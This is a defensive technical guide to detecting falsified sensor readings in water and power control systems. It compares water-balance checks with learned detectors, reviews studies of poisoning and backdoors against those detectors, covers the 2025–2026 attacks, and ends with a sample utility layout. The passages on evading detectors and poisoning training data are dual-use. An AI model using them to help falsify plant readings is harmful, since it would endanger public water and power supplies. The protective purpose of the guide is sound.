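Neither kind of detector can do much to protect a meter whose readings are only weakly related to the others. The engineer can find such meters by trying to predict each reading from all the rest. Suppose the other readings predict one tank's level to within 5 centimetres but another's only to within a metre. A false level for the second tank could be off by most of a metre without either kind of detector flagging it, so a second gauge on that tank would help more than any software.

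A learned detector needs data that cover normal operation, and operation has to stay the same long enough to collect and use them. If collecting the data takes eight weeks and the plant changes its pumping schedule every four, the detector will always be out of date. A physics model works better when the schedule changes, because water is conserved under any schedule, but worse after physical changes, such as a new pipe that nobody has added to the model.

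False alarms also take time to investigate. At 20 minutes each, the roughly 37 a day from Xu and colleagues' autoencoder would take more than 12 hours, and the five left after their second check would still take more than an hour and a half. A small utility may not have that much time, or anyone who can tell whether a neural network needs retraining. It can probably run a water-balance check, because the person who receives the alarm can redo the arithmetic.

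| Situation | Lead with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a current model and many spare meters | State estimation, with alarms for residuals that are too large or too small | A learned detector, for readings that fit the equations but not the grid's usual operation |
| Tanks, pumps and pipes with flow meters | Water balances and pump checks | PCA on all the signals |
| Steady chemical dosing or filtration without good equations | PCA or an autoencoder | The controllers' switching rules |
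| Process that often changes its product or schedule | Checks on individual pieces of equipment | A learned detector for each operating mode, if staff can maintain them |
| Few overlapping meters | More meters | Regular readings by hand |

The evidence is best for the second and third rows, which draw on the BATADAL and SWaT results. The fourth row is mostly inference, since the benchmarks contain few changes in how a plant operates.

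### What running both gains

Running both kinds of detector helps only if at least one of them responds to the attack. The false readings that Xiao and Weng simulated on power grids evaded the grid test 95.1% of the time and the learned detector 96.9% of the time. Each detector's threshold allows false alarms on 5% of clean readings. If the two detectors raise alarms independently, the pair flags about 7.8% of the false readings (1 − 0.951 × 0.969) and about 9.8% of the clean ones (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

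With a set of readings every four seconds, the pair would raise about 71 alarms an hour during the attack, compared with 88 on an ordinary day. But 5% is only the designed alarm rate, so a quieter hour is weak evidence of an attack, and the pair gives no useful warning.

This result doesn't depend much on the two detectors' alarms being independent. If the alarms overlapped as much as possible, the pair would flag 4.9% of the false readings and 5% of the clean ones. If they never overlapped, the pair would flag 8% and 10%.

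The pair is far more useful against an attack that only one detector misses. Suppose each detector has a residual with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of readings in total. A single detector can then use a threshold of 1.96. Two detectors have to share the 5%, so each gets about 2.5% and a threshold of 2.24. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the shares of attacked readings that raise an alarm are:

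| Effect of the attack | Physical check alone | Learned detector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both residuals unchanged | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Moves the physical check's residual by 4 | 98% | 5% | 96% |
| Moves the learned detector's residual by 4 | 5% | 98% | 96% |
| Moves both residuals by 2 | 52% | 52% | 65% |

Dividing the allowed false alarms between two detectors lowers the detection rate by two percentage points for an attack that the single detector would have caught, but raises it by 91 points for one that it would have missed. A utility can't know which attack it will face, so using both is worthwhile if it can maintain them.

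Combining two learned detectors would usually help less, because they tend to miss the same attacks. On BATADAL, all six learned detectors in the 2026 comparison did badly on the same four concealed attacks.

An operator can also require both detectors to agree. This cuts false alarms to 0.25% if the detectors are independent, but an attacker then needs to evade only one of them. Requiring agreement makes sense before an expensive step, such as shutting down a treatment line, but not for a first warning.

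### When the plant model goes wrong

A physical model describes the plant as it was at the model's last update. Since then, pumps may have worn, pipes may have roughened, and an electrician may have left a breaker open without telling the control room. Suppose a worn pump fills a tank at 2.85 cubic metres an hour instead of 3. If the tank has a base of two square metres and its water balance still uses the old figure, the predicted level will rise 7.5 centimetres an hour too fast.

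An error like this keeps the same sign, whereas noise averages out, so someone should plot each check's average residual about once a week. A sudden jump that coincides with an entry in the maintenance log probably has a harmless cause. A slow drift suggests wear, but a leak or a carefully falsified reading could look the same, so the engineer should measure the pump's flow with a portable meter before changing the model. Refitting the model to the plant's own readings would build any false value into it, so corrupted data can spoil a physical model as well as a learned one.

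On a grid, engineers should also repeat the search for critical meters after any lasting change to the lines.

### When normal operation drifts

A learned detector becomes unreliable when normal operation no longer resembles the training data. The first sign is usually a rise in false alarms across many sensors. Operators can then retrain the detector on recent data instead of raising the alarm threshold.

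Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, describe periodic retraining as common practice in industrial plants. They assume that the detector retrains only on readings that raised no alarm. This keeps obvious attacks out of the training data, but it also excludes any sudden legitimate change, which the detector most needs to learn, and includes every attack the detector missed.

They tested whether an attacker could exploit this to make an autoencoder accept an attack it would normally detect. As in their evasion study, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector but had to send it the same false readings as the PLC. The autoencoder resisted all ten SWaT attacks at their original size. Weakened versions of four attacks got through, one only because it was too small to raise an alarm. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm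 threshold stopped the other.

In a less reassuring follow-up, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) rebuilt seven of the attacks on normal SWaT data. Each succeeded in at least one setting, and six still succeeded when the detector examined 30 readings at a time. But the attacker often had to supply more false data than the detector's original training set contained, which takes long enough for the plant to change or for an operator to notice.

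The detector in these tests was also looser than it needed to be. It used thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1, although the researchers found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on SWaT. Lower thresholds made the attacks harder or stopped them. The original finding that poisoning has limited power therefore holds up fairly well, if "limited" means slow and difficult rather than impossible.

Running two detectors makes an attack harder still. On artificial signals, corrupting one of two autoencoders took five or eight batches of false data, depending on which one, but corrupting both took 62. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) found that false data prepared for an autoencoder never hid the attack from a convolutional network across 70 combinations of settings. The data did shrink the convolutional network's residual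 by a similar amount, so a looser threshold might have let the attack through. They also report that a simulated chemical plant was a difficult target because its controllers react to disturbances.

### Backdoors and contaminated archives

Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested backdoors, which are weaknesses planted in a detector during training and used later. The attacker could change the training data, as a dishonest supplier might, and later alter some of the SCADA data sent to the detector. Over 14 BATADAL attacks, an autoencoder's average recall fell from 0.58 to 0.19, and it missed two attacks completely. When the attacker was limited to one PLC's equipment, recall fell only to 0.52.

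The recall of 0.19 comes from the attack's most successful settings, so it is close to a best case for the attacker. In a separate test with ten random seeds, the same type of backdoor left recall between 0.44 and 0.55. Even so, a utility should be wary of a detector that arrives already trained, because a backdoored network behaves normally until somebody uses the backdoor and may therefore pass every acceptance test. The utility can ask the supplier for the training data. It can also run a separate rule that flags any combination of pump and valve states the plant never uses. Such a rule would probably have exposed these attacks.

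Training data can also be contaminated by accident, for example when someone exports a month of historian data that includes an unnoticed attack. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues contaminated the training data of 11 detectors for SWaT. Adding attacked readings equal to 1% of the normal data cut an LSTM autoencoder's F1 from 0.88 to 0.44. For the detectors that examine one set of readings at a time, 1% was less than an hour of readings. The table gives the largest loss for six of the detectors at contamination levels up to 10%.

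| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 | 139.9 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares a reading with its nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 36.5 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 | 117.1 |
| Support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 | 17.1 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 | 1.5 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 4.5 |

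PCA initially scored lower than both autoencoders, but in the worst case it scored much higher, at about 0.77 compared with 0.57 and 0.44. Adding moderate random noise to normal readings did little harm to any detector.

The comparison with the LSTM is rough, because the LSTM classified windows of 30 readings while the other detectors classified single readings. Ozbek and colleagues also set every threshold on clean data with labelled attacks. A utility with a contaminated historian wouldn't have such data, so its results could be worse. Still, the comparison is a good reason to prefer PCA for a utility that can't be sure its archive is clean.

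Together, these studies support retraining rarely and deliberately. Engineers can keep a reviewed original training set and hold back new data for a month or two, so that any incident has time to be discovered. Physical checks can screen the new data in the meantime. Before putting a retrained detector into service, engineers should run it on a fixed set of simulated attacks. If it detects fewer of them than the old version did, they should keep the old version in service until they find out why.

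### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

Recent attackers have mostly done their damage without carefully falsified readings. On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and attacked two combined heat and power plants. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, says in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that the farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. At the larger heat plant, security software blocked malware meant to wipe the computers. The report lists loss of view and loss of control among the techniques used against industrial equipment, but not falsified readings.

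The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers stopped its controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. Plant staff first assumed that contractors doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake.

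A detector that compares sensor readings would have had little evidence of the attack until the controllers stopped. A network traffic monitor could have raised an alarm days earlier, because the attackers had begun exploring the plant's network between 18 and 25 December. They came in through a private mobile network, and CERT Polska now recommends monitoring such links for traffic that departs from its expected pattern, which is also a form of anomaly detection.

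Attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems in July 2026, according to Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) figures in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. They changed passwords and network addresses, and the attacks led to boil-water notices and manual operation. Reports suggest an Iranian group was responsible, but this is uncertain. ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities* describes disruption in at least seven states, including at a treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, that temporarily went offline. By early August, there were reports of possible intrusions in a dozen states but no widespread disruption to supply or treatment, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026).

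The FBI advisory, which the agencies updated on 22 July, describes attackers in the wider American campaign manipulating the data on operators' displays. *Escalating Cyber Threats to U.S. Water Systems*, a summary of the federal findings by the law firm Frantz Ward, adds interference with software-based sensors. Neither source suggests that the attackers calculated false readings of the kind researchers use to evade an autoencoder. The reported effects of the July attacks were mainly lockouts and altered settings.

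Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* describes a federal warning that attackers are using AI-assisted scripts to find vulnerable controllers and try to read and change their programs. An attacker who can change a controller's program can also change what the controller reports.

### Where detectors fit among other protections

Official advice after these attacks starts with restricting access. Maryland Rural Water Association told its members in *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* that CISA urges utilities to take their controllers off the public internet. After the Polish attack, CISA and the Department of Energy advised operators to change default passwords immediately and to require suppliers to enforce this in future, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. Because many customers of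 the same contractor may share one vulnerable set-up, WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* tells utilities to contact their contractors and vendors rather than wait to hear from them.

These steps cost much less than a detector and would stop many attackers before they could change any readings. The next priority is equipment that prevents the worst damage even if every computer fails, such as a pressure relief valve or a float switch. Detectors come after that because they only alert someone to a problem. Protected meters make detectors harder to evade. Moving-target defences suit large grids better than small utilities.

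Money and staff limit how far down this list a utility can get. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Jones (2026) reported in August that support was growing for stricter oversight and more funding, in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*.

### A sample layout for a small water utility

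A hypothetical utility serves 3,000 people from one well, a small treatment building and a storage tank. Two operators take turns being on call, a contractor looks after the PLC, and nobody is on site at night. The PLC has no connection to the public internet.

The first protection is a float switch near the top of the tank, wired directly to the well pump's power supply. It stops the pump when the water gets too high, whatever the PLC reports. The chlorine pump draws from a small container that holds about a day's supply, which limits how much chlorine a runaway pump could add to the water.

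The main check is an hourly water balance. The tank has a base of 50 square metres, and it typically takes in 40 cubic metres an hour and releases 30. If each flow meter has a 2% error, the errors are 0.8 and 0.6 cubic metres, which combine to √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1 cubic metre, or 2 centimetres of water in the tank. The level sensor has an error of 1 centimetre, so the difference between two readings has an error of 1.4 centimetres. The residual's standard deviation is then √(4 + 2), or about 2.4 centimetres.

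An alarm limit of 10 centimetres is about four standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed and independent from hour to hour, noise alone would exceed it less than once in two years. But real flow meters can read slightly high or low for months, so the operators should watch the residuals for a few weeks before trusting that limit.

An attacker could still hide an error of almost 10 centimetres every hour, or a metre in a little over ten hours. The tank needs the float switch because it can be unattended for that long overnight. A second test that adds up the residuals would reduce the error an attacker could hide.

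| Check | How often | Who receives the alarm | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings still arrive and still vary | Every five minutes | On-call operator | Read the mechanical gauge on the tank |
| Water balance for the tank | Every hour | On-call operator | Compare the gauge with the screen, and run the pump by hand if they disagree |
| Pump status, flow, pressure and motor current agree | Every five minutes | On-call operator | Go to the pump, and stop it at its own switch if it is running dry |
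| Chlorine used matches water treated | Every hour | On-call operator | Test a sample by hand. If it is unsafe, stop the well and chlorine pumps, and test the tank before supplying the town from it |
| New connections, changed passwords or a changed PLC program | As they happen | On-call operator and contractor | Disconnect remote access and save the logs |
| PCA on all the signals, with both Q and T² | Every hour | Operator on the next working day | Compare with the maintenance log |

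Any of the first five checks can raise an alarm that wakes somebody up. If the utility accepts one false alarm a week from all five together, each check can raise one about every five weeks. For an hourly check, that is one false alarm in 840 tests. The alarms should reach the operator's phone from a separate device that receives the plant's data but can't send commands to the plant. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the SCADA computer could block the alarms.

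PCA alarms do not wake anyone because they are harder to interpret than the others and often have innocent causes, such as a surge in demand during a fire. PCA covers cases the other checks miss, such as a pump that runs at an unusual hour while every balance still holds. The contractor retrains it twice a year on data that the operators have checked against their logs.

None of these checks operates a pump or valve by itself. If they did, an attacker could cut off the town's water just by causing alarms. The float switch can act automatically because false readings on the network don't reach it.

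If the gauge and the screen disagree, the operator disconnects remote access before repairs begin. At the smaller Polish heat plant, staff began their recovery at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. Restoring the controllers to their factory settings also erased the logs, so the contractor should copy the PLC's logs before reloading its program from a backup that the utility keeps offline.

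The utility should report the event even if a broken sensor seems more likely than an attack. The Polish plant reported its shutdown for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Operators also need to practise running the plant by hand a few times a year. Wastewater Digest reports that manual operation kept water systems in Minnesota safe during the 2026 attacks.
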